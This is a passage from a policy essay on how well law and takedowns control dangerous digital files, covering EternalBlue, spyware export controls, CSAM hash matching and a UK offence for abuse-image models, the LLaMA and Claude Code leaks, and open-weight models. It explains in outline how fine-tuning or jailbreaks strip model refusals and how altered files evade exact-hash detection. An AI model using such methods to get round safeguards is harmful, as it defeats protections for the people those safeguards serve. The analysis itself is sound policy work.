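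NotPetya's costs are better documented than WannaCry's because several of the victims were listed companies, which have to report large losses. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) collects the figures for eight of them. Merck, a drug company, lost $670 million, FedEx $400 million and Maersk $300 million. Together, the eight lost about $1.8 billion. The paper also compares the profits of these companies' customers with those of similar firms, and estimates that the customers lost another $7.3 billion because their suppliers could not deliver.

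EternalBlue was only partly responsible for these losses, because NotPetya also used a password-stealing tool that was already circulating among hackers. Once NotPetya had infected one unpatched computer, it could collect an administrator's password there and use it to enter patched computers on the same network. A company could therefore lose most of its machines even if it had patched almost all of them.

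### Patches in place of a recall

The NSA could not get EternalBlue back, but it could help Microsoft fix the flaw that EternalBlue exploited. After the Shadow Brokers' first release in August 2016, Obama administration officials decided that the stolen exploits had lost much of their intelligence value and that the NSA should warn the companies affected. Microsoft therefore had a patch ready a month before EternalBlue became public. If the Shadow Brokers had published EternalBlue without first revealing that they had NSA tools, every computer with the flaw might have been open to attack while Microsoft worked on a fix.

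A patch protects only the computers whose owners install it. The NHS's technology agency sent urgent alerts in March and April 2017, but it could not order hospitals to act, and the health department had no formal way of checking whether they did. The agency had inspected computer security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so their owners could have installed the patch. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon official, thought the warning had been too quiet, because no senior official had told the public how serious the flaw was.

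WannaCry stopped early because of a mistake or an odd choice by its makers. Before locking a computer, the program tried to contact an unregistered web address, and if it got an answer, it shut down. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the address and registered it. That triggered the "kill switch" and halted the attack a little over seven hours after it began, according to Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack*. Of the 34 English trusts with locked computers, 29 were in the two regions that WannaCry had hit early in the day. Bossert admitted that the United States had been lucky and did not expect to be so lucky again. NotPetya struck six weeks after WannaCry, and nobody found a switch that could stop it worldwide.

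Many owners took years to protect their machines. A security researcher told SecurityWeek that about 2.3 million devices still exposed the old file-sharing system to the internet in 2018, although some may have had the patch. In 2020, more than 100 sources a day were still attacking with EternalBlue, according to Dark Reading's *EternalBlue Longevity Underscores Patching Problem*. More than five years after the patch, Kopriva (2022), in *EternalBlue 5 years after WannaCry and NotPetya*, found 5,565 apparently vulnerable machines on the open internet. Some were decoys set up by researchers, but this kind of search also misses machines inside private networks.

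Even so, patching protects a computer from a direct attack with EternalBlue however many copies of the exploit exist, which no takedown could have done. No single patch can protect against a general-purpose AI model. If someone uses a stolen or open-weight model to find flaws in software, each flaw needs its own fix, and the attacker can keep using the model to look for more. Defenders can use similar models to find flaws first, but they still depend on millions of owners to install the fixes. For other uses, such as fraud or help with making a biological weapon, there may be no software flaw to patch.

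### Export controls on intrusion software

The NSA makes hacking tools for its own use, but private companies sell similar tools to governments. In the early 2010s, researchers kept finding such spyware on the computers of journalists and dissidents. Several governments tried to restrict this trade through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries (41 at the time) that agree on lists of weapons and sensitive technology. Each member controls exports of the listed items under its own laws and decides which sales to allow.

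In December 2013 the members added an entry on "intrusion software", which they defined as software that evades a computer's monitoring or protection to take or change data, or to make the computer run someone else's instructions. The entry covered the systems for creating, delivering and communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

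Security researchers objected that defenders need the same technology. A researcher who reports a flaw often has to explain exactly how to exploit it. Otherwise, the software's maker may not believe the report or be able to fix the problem. Someone in Paris who had discovered the flaw behind EternalBlue might have needed an export licence to explain it fully to Microsoft in the United States. Companies also hire testers to break into their networks and identify weaknesses.

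When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, Google warned that it might need thousands of licences, some of them just to discuss flaws with its own foreign engineers. The department withdrew the proposal, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate the entry.

The members changed the entry in December 2017. They exempted technology that people exchange to report a flaw or respond to an attack. They also narrowed the wording from communicating with intrusion software to commanding and controlling it, and exempted ordinary tools for updating software. The US rule took effect only in March 2022, more than eight years after the original entry.

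Export licences restrain a spyware company only if its government is willing to refuse them. Italy gave the Milan company Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015. That July, hackers published the company's internal files, which showed sales to governments with poor human rights records, including Sudan's. Italy revoked the broad licence in 2016, so the company had to apply separately for each sale outside the European Union. Israel is not a Wassenaar member but follows its lists. Its defence ministry approved exports of Pegasus, NSO Group's program for breaking into phones. Researchers later found Pegasus on the phones of journalists and activists in many countries.

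### Sanctions on spyware firms

The United States then acted against the companies directly. In November 2021 the Commerce Department put NSO and another Israeli company, Candiru, on a list of firms that Americans need a licence to supply with US technology. In 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatened US security or that foreign governments had misused. In March 2024 the Treasury sanctioned Intellexa, a group of companies behind the spyware Predator. It froze any American assets belonging to Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, and several of the companies, and banned Americans from doing business with them.

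These measures hurt because spyware companies need investors, banks and suppliers. NSO struggled with its debts and cut staff. The American defence contractor L3Harris dropped plans to buy NSO's technology in 2022 after the White House objected. But NSO stayed in business, and a group of American investors took control of it in 2025. Google's security researchers reported in December 2025 that Intellexa was still supplying customers with exploits for previously unknown flaws.

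The American government has also been inconsistent. In August 2025 it lifted a hold on a contract between its immigration enforcement agency and Paragon, an Israeli-founded spyware company. On 30 December 2025 the Treasury removed three people linked to Intellexa from its sanctions list but kept Dilian on it.

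## Illegal images of children and the AI models that make them

If the law can control any kind of digital file, it should be able to control sexual images of children. No government defends these images, whereas governments disagree about spyware and some buy it. Nearly every country bans the images, and in many countries it is a crime just to possess a copy. The law that film studios used against DeCSS banned offering the program to the public but not keeping it. Large internet companies also search their own services for sexual images of children and report the users who upload them.

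### How fingerprint matching works

Two organisations do much of this work. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) has run the American reporting line, the CyberTipline, since 1998. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, looks for illegal images online and gets websites to remove them. Both give companies lists of fingerprints, short strings of bits calculated from known images. A search for a known image works as follows:

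1. Analysts confirm that the image is illegal. At NCMEC they review it at least three times.
2. A program calculates the image's fingerprint, and the organisation adds it to the list. The list contains no images, so a company can use it without holding illegal material.
3. When a user uploads a file, the company's software calculates its fingerprint and compares it with the list.
4. If the two match, the company can block the file. American law requires US companies to report suspected material they become aware of to NCMEC, which passes the reports to police forces around the world. The law does not require them to search for it.

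Hashes like BitTorrent's miss any copy that someone has cropped or resized. Image matching therefore also uses fingerprints based on how a picture looks, such as its pattern of light and dark areas. A resized copy's fingerprint has nearly the same bits as the original's, and the software reports a match if only a few bits differ.

Accepting near matches also produces false ones. Suppose a fingerprint has 64 bits, each as random as a coin toss, and the software allows up to five to differ. Two unrelated pictures would match about once in 2.2 trillion comparisons. But a company that compares every upload with a list of 12 million fingerprints would wrongly flag about one upload in 180,000, or thousands a day on a service with a billion daily uploads. Longer fingerprints make false matches much rarer.

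Matching detects only images that someone has already found and listed. British police have a database of millions of files from past investigations and can check a phone against it in about 15 seconds. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the scan will miss a newly made image if the phone contains nothing from the database.

Matching also works only if a company can see the file. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient can read a message, so the service carrying it has nothing to compare. The IWF wants such services to check images on the user's device before encrypting them, which would put a search program on every customer's phone. Companies also don't see files that people keep on a disk at home or share over a peer-to-peer network.

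Many companies that could search do not use the lists. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, 78 companies were using its list at the end of 2025, although more than 2,000 had registered to make reports. About 300 companies made reports that year, and five of them made more than 75% of the industry's reports. A company may make few reports because few of its users are offenders or because it does not search for the images.

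Britain is moving from voluntary searches to compulsory ones. Some platforms now have to register with the National Crime Agency and report what they detect, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports*. In November 2026 the government announced laws that will make pornography sites use detection technology, according to DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026). The same month, the communications regulator, Ofcom, proposed tougher rules for platforms. The rules also cover AI-generated images and carry fines of up to 10% of a company's global revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026).

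### What the yearly figures show

The two organisations count different things, so adding their figures together would be misleading. The IWF's figures come from its *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* (2026).

| 2025 | NCMEC | IWF |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 21.3 million received | 451,210 assessed, of which 311,610 confirmed |
| Fingerprints on its list | More than 12.1 million | 3.2 million |
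| Speed of removal | 2.6 days on average after a notice | 88% within 24 hours for material hosted in the UK |

NCMEC's reports contained 55.7 million images and videos, but only 38% were unique. One child's images have circulated for 20 years and have appeared more than 1.4 million times in the files companies send to NCMEC.

Changes in reporting can greatly alter the totals. Reports to NCMEC fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because companies could bundle reports of the same viral file, according to the campaign group Fight the New Drug. Platforms' reports of child sex trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, after a new law required companies to report it.

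The AI figures need even more careful interpretation. NCMEC received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. But 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon's AI services, which had found suspected images in training data and supplied nothing police could act on. Of the remainder, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), about 145,000 reports concerned users altering existing abuse images with AI tools, 30,000 concerned attempts to generate new ones, and 7,000 concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made images. Another 133,000 did not contain enough information to show how anyone had used AI.

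The IWF warns that its figures do not measure global prevalence. In 2025, 64% of the reports it assessed came from its own searches, so it would find more if it hired more analysts. Still, search effort alone can hardly explain the growth in AI-generated videos. The IWF found 3,443 in 2025, a rise of 26,385%, which implies it found only 13 the year before. Several open-weight video models came out in 2025, and IWF analysts saw offenders start using them immediately. AI-generated images are increasing too. The IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, as Pandey reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

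These figures measure how much material searchers find, how often it is a repeat and how quickly websites remove it, but they cannot measure how much exists on private disks or in encrypted messages. If a large messaging service encrypted its traffic, reports would fall even if its users behaved the same.

### The British offence of possessing an image generator

Offenders can use AI to make new images that are not on any fingerprint list. The British government says offenders fine-tune ordinary AI models to make these images, and that some sell the resulting models to other offenders. They may sell a complete model or a LoRA, a small add-on file that contains only changes to an existing model's weights.

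British law already banned AI-generated abuse images, but not the models made to produce them. Parliament closed this gap for England and Wales in April 2026 with section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and the government says the offence will also apply in Scotland and Northern Ireland. The section makes it a crime to make or adapt "a thing" for creating sexual abuse images of children, or for helping to create them. It also bans possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence covers weight files, add-ons and websites that generate images on request. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

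The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the model for. A general image model is lawful even if a user could make an illegal image with it, and the government says the law will not criminalise AI developers. One model could therefore be illegal while another with similar abilities is lawful. Prosecutors would need evidence of purpose, such as the training images, the file name or the seller's messages.

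People charged with possession have a defence if they can prove either that they received the model without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or that they did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect. Other defences protect police work, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, and ministers can authorise other organisations to hold such models for testing.

A website that stores users' files commits no offence if it did not know what a file was when the user uploaded it, and removes it promptly on finding out. Without this exemption, a site with millions of models would risk prosecution for every file it had not examined. But with the exemption, section 72 alone gives a site little reason to examine the files it stores.

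Section 72 was not yet in force in late August 2026, when the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked it as "prospective", so nobody could be prosecuted under it. A minister has to set the starting date. Some other parts of the Act began on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), but there has been no sign since then of an order starting section 72. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) contains police guidance on separate offences, which cover "nudification" tools for making fake intimate images.

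### What model-sharing sites removed

People share image models and add-ons mainly through two sites, Civitai and Hugging Face. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) includes removal figures that Civitai gave to Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, which did not check them. By April 2025, Civitai had removed 258 models made to produce sexual images of children and blocked 380 attempts to upload one. It had also taken down 282 models because they could produce such images, and let 15 of them return after changes.

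Civitai learns of most such models from its users. It then adds the model's fingerprint to a list, blocks new uploads of the same file and searches its collection every day for other copies. It does not test new models before publishing them, and says no automated technology for this exists.

Invoke, a company that sells image-generation software, checks uploads against a similar list from Thorn and had never found a match on its hosted service. Its customers may never have tried to upload a listed model, or they may have uploaded altered ones. The free, open-source version of its software also blocks listed models, but Invoke gets no data from that version, so it cannot tell how often this happens.

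The best evidence about copies on other sites concerns models that make sexual images in general, most of which do not depict children. In May 2025, under pressure from new regulations and payment companies, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. Users then saved more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Hugging Face's rules prohibited such models, but some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

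*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of an anonymous online forum, found links to 1,451 sexual-image models. Almost all were on a single archive site that keeps models other sites have removed. On the archive, 63% of the models had been deleted from their original site at least once but could still be downloaded.

That is a poor result for deletion, but the study also found that 99.6% of the archived models had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai. Those two companies could have kept nearly all of the models off their sites if they had been able to recognise them in time. Some uploaders would have gone straight to the archive instead, but they would have reached far fewer people there.

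### Why an altered model is hard to recognise

Civitai's list catches identical files. Compressing a model by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 changes nearly every byte of the file, so an exact fingerprint no longer matches, but the model generates much the same images. A little extra fine-tuning has a similar effect.

Image fingerprints can still match an altered picture because they measure how it looks, and the altered picture is only useful if it still looks like the original. A model matters because of what it generates, and nobody can tell what that is by looking at the file.

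A site could run a model to find out what it makes, but this might create illegal images, and testing every upload would take too much computing power. Names and descriptions are unreliable, since uploaders choose them. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) notes that uploaders can also hide a model's purpose through the way they train it, which would be a problem even for sites with more staff than Civitai.

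Researchers are therefore looking for ways to identify a model's purpose without generating any images. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) proposes feeding random noise into a model with the add-on attached, recording the activity inside its network, and stopping before it produces a picture. Add-ons for sexual images shift this activity in a recognisable way.

Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, do not run the model at all. A LoRA adds a table of changes, Δ*W*, to a table of the original model's weights. Mathematicians can split Δ*W* into a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest:

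Δ*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each σ is a number that measures a pattern's strength, and each *u* and *v* is a list of numbers that describes the pattern's direction. The fingerprint is *u*₁, which comes from the strongest pattern. Doubling every change in the table doubles each σ but leaves *u*₁ the same. The fingerprint also survived added noise and reduced precision, and it identified what a LoRA had been trained on even across different base models.

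These results are promising, but Africa and colleagues used the age of people in ordinary pictures as a harmless stand-in for illegal content. A site that adopted the method would still have to find out how often it misses real cases or flags innocent add-ons. The test also works only where a site's operators are willing to run it, and the operators of an archive of deleted models are not.

Developers can also act before they release a model. Stability AI filtered adult images out of the training data for version 2 of Stable Diffusion, its open-weight image generator. Kamachee and colleagues found 186 adult variants of that version on Civitai, compared with 37,075 for version 1 and 19,015 for a later model. Users may have disliked version 2 for other reasons too, and enough fine-tuning can restore a missing ability. But the filter made each person do more work to misuse the model, and most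 seem to have chosen a different one.

### What strict enforcement achieves

Enforcement has largely driven this material off British web hosts. Of the 310,437 web addresses the IWF acted on in 2025, only 951 were hosted in the UK, which the charity attributes to fast removal. Bulgaria hosted 28%, the United States 16% and the Netherlands 11%. When a site closes, its operators often reopen it under a slightly different address. One IWF analyst described seeing the same thousands of files "re uploaded almost immediately".

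Removal is still worth the effort, because a victim is harmed again each time another person sees the images. Halving the number of viewers reduces that harm, even if thousands of copies remain.

Because possession is banned, a match can lead police to a person as well as a file, which takedowns of films and gun files did not do. NCMEC referred more than 18.8 million reports to law enforcement in 2025 and marked about 53,000 as urgent. No police force could investigate millions of reports one by one, and more than a tenth of those from companies lacked enough information to show where the offence took place. But some investigations reach whole groups. In early 2025, police in several countries made dozens of arrests in an online community that shared AI-generated abuse images, according to Kamachee and colleagues. It is much harder to know how many people the risk of prison deters, because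 they leave no record.

A government that banned possession of a dangerous AI model would give its police similar powers over any copy they found, but they would probably find fewer copies. Companies detect offenders by matching the images they send against known illegal images, whereas someone who has downloaded a model can run it at home without uploading anything.

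## Two leaks of AI software: LLaMA and Claude Code

In March 2023 people began running leaked copies of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, on their own computers. Three years later Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its tool for writing software. Both companies sent takedown notices, but neither could get every copy removed. Meta lost control of the model itself, whereas the Claude Code leak contained no model weights, so Anthropic still controlled who could use its models.

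### How LLaMA got out

LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta reported that the second smallest did better on most tests than GPT-3, an OpenAI model more than ten times its size. Researchers could apply for the weights if they agreed not to use them commercially. Everyone Meta approved received complete files with no copy protection, so Meta had to trust them to keep to the agreement.

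| Date in 2023 | Days after the announcement | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 0 | Meta announces LLaMA and invites applications |
| 3 March | 7 | Someone posts a torrent of the weights, and the link appears on the message board 4chan |
| 4 March | 8 | A user proposes adding links to copies on Hugging Face to Meta's own instructions |
| 6 March | 10 | Meta asks Hugging Face to remove copies, and it does |
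| 10 March | 14 | Georgi Gerganov releases llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA on a laptop |
| 13 March | 17 | Stanford researchers present Alpaca, a fine-tuned version |
| 20 March | 24 | Meta sends GitHub, a site for sharing program code, a notice about a download script |

The four LLaMA models together had about 118 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the files totaled 236 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit-per-second household connection could download in a little over five hours. Because the files spread through BitTorrent, Meta had no central server to shut down. One user suggested on Meta's GitHub page that the company use the torrent to save bandwidth.

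Meta's takedown notices removed some of the most convenient sources. The script that GitHub took down contained only instructions for fetching the weights from another site. Meta told reporters that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but it still thought the release struck the right balance between openness and responsibility.

### LLaMA on home computers

Most home computers in 2023 could not run LLaMA as Meta had released it. Even the smallest version took up 14 gigabytes, and its code was written for expensive graphics chips. Gerganov's program ran on an ordinary processor and could store each weight in four bits instead of sixteen, which cut the smallest model to about 3.5 gigabytes. Within days, hobbyists had it running on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card. The Pi took about ten seconds to produce each word fragment.

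The largest version still needed about 33 gigabytes after the same compression, more memory than most laptops had. Some people therefore lacked the hardware to use the best LLaMA model, but could still use the smaller ones.

The original LLaMA could continue a text but was poor at following instructions. The Stanford team fixed this for less than $600 by fine-tuning the smallest version on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written. The team, which had obtained LLaMA legitimately, published the examples and the method but not the fine-tuned weights, so anyone with a leaked copy of LLaMA could repeat the work.

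The licence had more effect on businesses than on hobbyists, because a company that built a product on leaked weights would have broken Meta's terms in public. In May 2023 the start-up MosaicML spent about $200,000 training a model of similar quality to the smallest LLaMA and licensed it for commercial use. Companies would have needed that model much less if they had felt free to use the leaked one. So Meta lost control of copies within a week, but its licence largely kept the model out of lawful business for a few months.

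### The senators' letter and Meta's change of policy

On 6 June 2023 US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have expected LLaMA to spread widely, given how little it had done to prevent this, and asked what risks it had assessed beforehand. As an example of possible misuse, they wrote that LLaMA, unlike ChatGPT, would produce a letter in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and asks for money.

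Six weeks later Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download and for most companies to use commercially. The leak had shown Meta that outside programmers would improve its models without pay. It was probably not the only reason for the release, since several of Meta's senior researchers had long favoured openness. Meta kept publishing weights, including a model with 405 billion parameters in July 2024 and the first Llama 4 models in April 2025. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which future models it released openly.

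### How Anthropic published its own code

Claude Code is a harness, the software around an AI model that lets it do a job. It selects the information the model receives, lets the model read files and run commands, and asks the user for permission where necessary. The model runs elsewhere. Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry where developers download software, and normally publishes only a version that computers can run but people find very hard to read.

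Version 2.1.88 also contained a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed program back to the original code. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that held all the source code. The archive contained about 512,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. Most reports date the release to 31 March 2026, though *Inside Claude Code* puts it on 30 March.

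Anthropic blamed human error. Boris Cherny, the engineer who leads Claude Code, said that staff had made a mistake in one of several manual steps in the release process. *Claude Code Source Leak*, a timeline by Kilo, which sells its own coding tool, relays a different theory, that a known bug in another piece of Anthropic's software had included the file. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, reports that an early version of Claude Code had also exposed its code in February 2025.

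The second leak spread within hours:

1. Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, found the file and posted about it on X, where the post got more than 32 million views.
2. Other users put the code on GitHub and copied it from each other.
3. Before sunrise a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, used an AI tool to rewrite the core of the program in another programming language, and published the result.
4. Anthropic withdrew the faulty version and sent GitHub a takedown notice.
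5. GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories, the online folders in which developers keep their projects.

Anthropic cut its demand to a small fraction of those repositories soon afterwards.

It is unclear how many copies people had made by then. *Inside Claude Code* reports more than 40,000, and Kilo counts 82,000 from the main copy alone. Both are far higher than GitHub's count of the repositories it disabled, and they may include copies of the rewrite.

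### Why one notice disabled 8,100 repositories

GitHub users can make personal copies, called forks, of other people's repositories. The original and its linked forks form a network. A copyright owner who wants forks removed must normally list each one. But if a network contains more than 100 repositories, and the owner states that all or most of the forks infringe as much as the original, GitHub disables the entire network.

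Anthropic (2025) had used this rule after the first leak. Its March 2025 notice, preserved in GitHub's public archive, names one repository and lists more than 100 forks. The sender had reviewed a "representative number" of the forks and believed most of the others infringed too. GitHub disabled all 438 repositories in the network.

In 2026 the same rule affected many innocent people. Some of the disabled repositories were forks of a public repository where Anthropic shares examples and documentation for Claude Code. PiunikaWeb (2026) describes one developer whose fork held only such material and another, Theo Browne, who had used his only to suggest an edit. The repository that Anthropic named had probably become part of the same network as Anthropic's public repository, so a demand against "the entire network" covered both. Cherny said that this was unintentional and that Anthropic was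 working with GitHub to fix it.

Within hours Anthropic had narrowed its demand to one repository and 96 forks, according to Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*. Those 97 repositories were about 1.2% of the ones GitHub had disabled. APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* gives the same numbers. Some of the other 8,000 or so may have contained leaked code that Anthropic had not identified, so the share that contained none is unknown. Several accounts, including Jenkins's title, give 8,100 as the number of notices, but it was the number of repositories disabled.

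GitHub did not check the claim first. Its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* says the company mainly checks whether a notice meets the legal requirements. If a user objects by sending a counter-notice, GitHub restores the files after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner goes to court. If Anthropic had not withdrawn most of its demand, an innocent developer could have waited up to two weeks to get their files back. Notices that cover many repositories are also common. Jenkins reports that 2,661 notices affected 47,288 GitHub repositories in 2025, an average of about 18 each.

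### Copies beyond GitHub's reach

Removing copies works only if it outpaces new copying. Anthropic managed this for a while on GitHub, where direct copies became harder to find. But users had also put the code on GitLawb, a service with no central operator who could answer a legal notice, according to IBTimes UK's *More Open Than OpenAI*. *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright* (2026), by the law firm Dykema, reports that such sites were still hosting the code two weeks after the leak.

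People who wanted the code faced other risks. Kilo reports that attackers registered malicious packages on npm under names that developers might download by mistake while trying to run the leaked code. These risks gave cautious companies good reason to avoid the code, but were unlikely to stop a competitor determined to study the design.

Jin's rewrite spread even faster than the direct copies. He used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to rebuild the core of Claude Code in Python instead of the original programming language, TypeScript. The project, Claw-Code, gathered 100,000 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, in about a day, faster than any earlier project on the site. Stars measure curiosity, however, and are weak evidence of whether the program worked as well as Claude Code. Claw-Code was still online at the end of April, when Jenkins wrote about it.

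### Whether copyright covers model weights

Takedown notices depend on copyright, and it is doubtful that copyright protects weights. American law requires a human author who has made creative choices. Engineers choose a model's training data and design, but an algorithm sets the individual weights, and no engineer could say why a given weight has the value it does.

The cost of training does not help the owner claim copyright in the weights. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that an alphabetical list of telephone subscribers had no copyright, however much work had gone into it. A developer could argue that choosing and arranging training data is creative, as editing an anthology is, but the weights do not contain the data in any recognisable arrangement. The European Union has a separate right for databases, but it rewards investment in collecting existing data, and training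 creates new numbers.

Meta never had to prove its claim to LLaMA's weights in court. Hugging Face and GitHub complied with its takedown notices because doing so protects a website from copyright claims. A host usually risks more by wrongly keeping a file, which may lead to a lawsuit, than by wrongly removing one, which usually just annoys a user. Even a weak claim can therefore get files removed from large companies' sites, but this incentive has no effect on BitTorrent users.

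The owner has two other legal tools, contracts and trade secret law. A contract binds the researchers who signed it but not the strangers who download a copy from them. Trade secret law can be used against a thief but helps little once the secret is widely known. A government that wanted to ban a dangerous model would need none of these tools, because it could prohibit distribution directly, as Britain has done with models made to generate sexual images of children.

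### Whether a machine-made rewrite infringes

Program code normally has much stronger copyright protection than weights, but Claude had reportedly written about 90% of Claude Code. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a US appeals court had refused copyright for an image whose creator named an AI system as the only author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, leaving open how much a person has to contribute when an AI system does most of the work. According to Evren's *Who Owns the Code Claude Wrote*, an artist in another case who had used more than 600 prompts was still waiting for a ruling in April, and no court had applied the *Thaler* rule to code from an AI coding tool.

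Lawyers disagree about what this means for Anthropic. Dykema thinks engineers who selected, arranged and revised the AI's output could hold copyright in those choices, which would be enough to act against complete copies. Venable's *When Proprietary Code Escapes* (2026) takes the stricter view that copyright does not protect code written largely by AI. If Venable is right, some of Anthropic's takedown demands may have had no legal basis, even against exact copies of the leaked files.

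Copyright protects the way a program is written, but not the idea behind it or the job it does. A company can therefore build a program that behaves just like a rival's, as long as it does not copy the way the rival's is written. The traditional precaution is a "clean room", in which one team studies the original and describes what it does, and a second team that has never seen the original writes new code from that description. Jin's overnight Python rewrite seems to have had no such separation.

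The writer Gergely Orosz argued that translating the code into Python probably put it outside Anthropic's copyright. Ball (2026), in *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction*, similarly notes that a programmer may generally study someone else's code and write something that works the same way. But a translation can infringe copyright in code, just as it can in a novel. Dykema points out that Anthropic could claim copyright in the program's structure as well as its exact wording. Dykema also doubts that fair use, the American exception for certain unlicensed copying, would excuse a close substitute for a product that was never meant to be public.

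Whether Claw-Code infringes Anthropic's copyright depends on how closely it follows the human-made parts of the original. Its developers say that independent audits found none of Anthropic's code in it, but Jenkins notes that without a direct comparison the claim remains legally untested. Ball suggests that Anthropic may not want to pursue copyright cases about AI aggressively. When authors sued the company for training its models on pirated books, its lawyers argued that its use of the books was different enough to excuse the copying. Anthropic settled that case for about $1.5 billion.

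### Why code can be rewritten and weights cannot

A programmer or an AI tool can read Claude Code, work out what each part does and rewrite it in different code. Nobody can do this with LLaMA's weights, because a person looking through those billions of numbers will not find a grammar rule or a passage about chemistry to restate. Someone with a copy can compress or fine-tune it, as Gerganov and the Stanford team did, but the result is still built on Meta's numbers.

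Without a model's weights, a developer has to train an equivalent, as MosaicML did, and training a leading system costs far more than training the smallest LLaMA. Even distillation requires a training run. Jin, by contrast, produced Claw-Code in a few hours. A ban on particular weights would therefore be harder to evade by imitation than a ban on a particular program, even though both are equally easy to copy.

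The Claude Code leak helped competitors understand Anthropic's methods, but it did not let them run Claude. Nolan and Ball both confirm that no model weights leaked. Anyone with the leaked program still had to send requests to a Claude model hosted by someone else, and Anthropic could keep refusing requests and closing accounts.

The leaked code revealed some of the ways Anthropic protects its models. According to Kilo, Claude Code inserted fake tool descriptions into its requests to spoil the data of anyone recording the exchanges to train a rival model. Another feature checked that requests came from a genuine copy of the program. Roy Paz, a security researcher quoted by Nolan, warned that details of Anthropic's internal systems could help skilled attackers look for ways round its safeguards. Anthropic could change those defences in later versions, whereas Meta could not change the copies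 of LLaMA on other people's disks.

Developers also saw a way to use the design without Claude. In the largest Reddit discussion Kilo found, people were working out how to build similar coding tools around open-weight models running on their own machines.

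## AI models published for anyone to download

LLaMA's weights leaked, but Meta released the weights of its next models deliberately, and Moonshot, DeepSeek and Amazon have also released theirs. Users of open-weight models can keep their data on their own machines, adapt a model to a narrow job and study how it works. But the developer can never take a released model back. In July 2026, US officials considered restricting Chinese models after a Chinese open-weight model came close to the best American ones, and most of the AI industry objected.

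### What a developer gives up

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that a developer who releases weights can no longer revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Companies that oppose restrictions accept part of this. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter they signed, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace.

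A developer that hosts a model usually filters requests and answers and trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Its staff can also look for suspicious patterns across many accounts. Someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the filters, and the developer never sees the requests. The trained refusals come with the weights, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can remove them by fine-tuning or get round them with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse.

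A developer that finds a flaw after release can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to switch to it. Owners of Windows computers had good reason to install the patch that stopped EternalBlue, even if many were slow to do so, whereas someone misusing an AI model would rather keep the flawed version.

Some leading open-weight models have few working safeguards to begin with. In 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, and its American counterpart jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a similar result for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the best closed models in ability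 but much further behind in safety.

A more cautious developer could train a model to refuse more firmly, but AISI warns in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that users can remove a model's safeguards once it is released. As with DeCSS, one skilled person can do this and post the result for everyone else.

### How far open models trail closed ones

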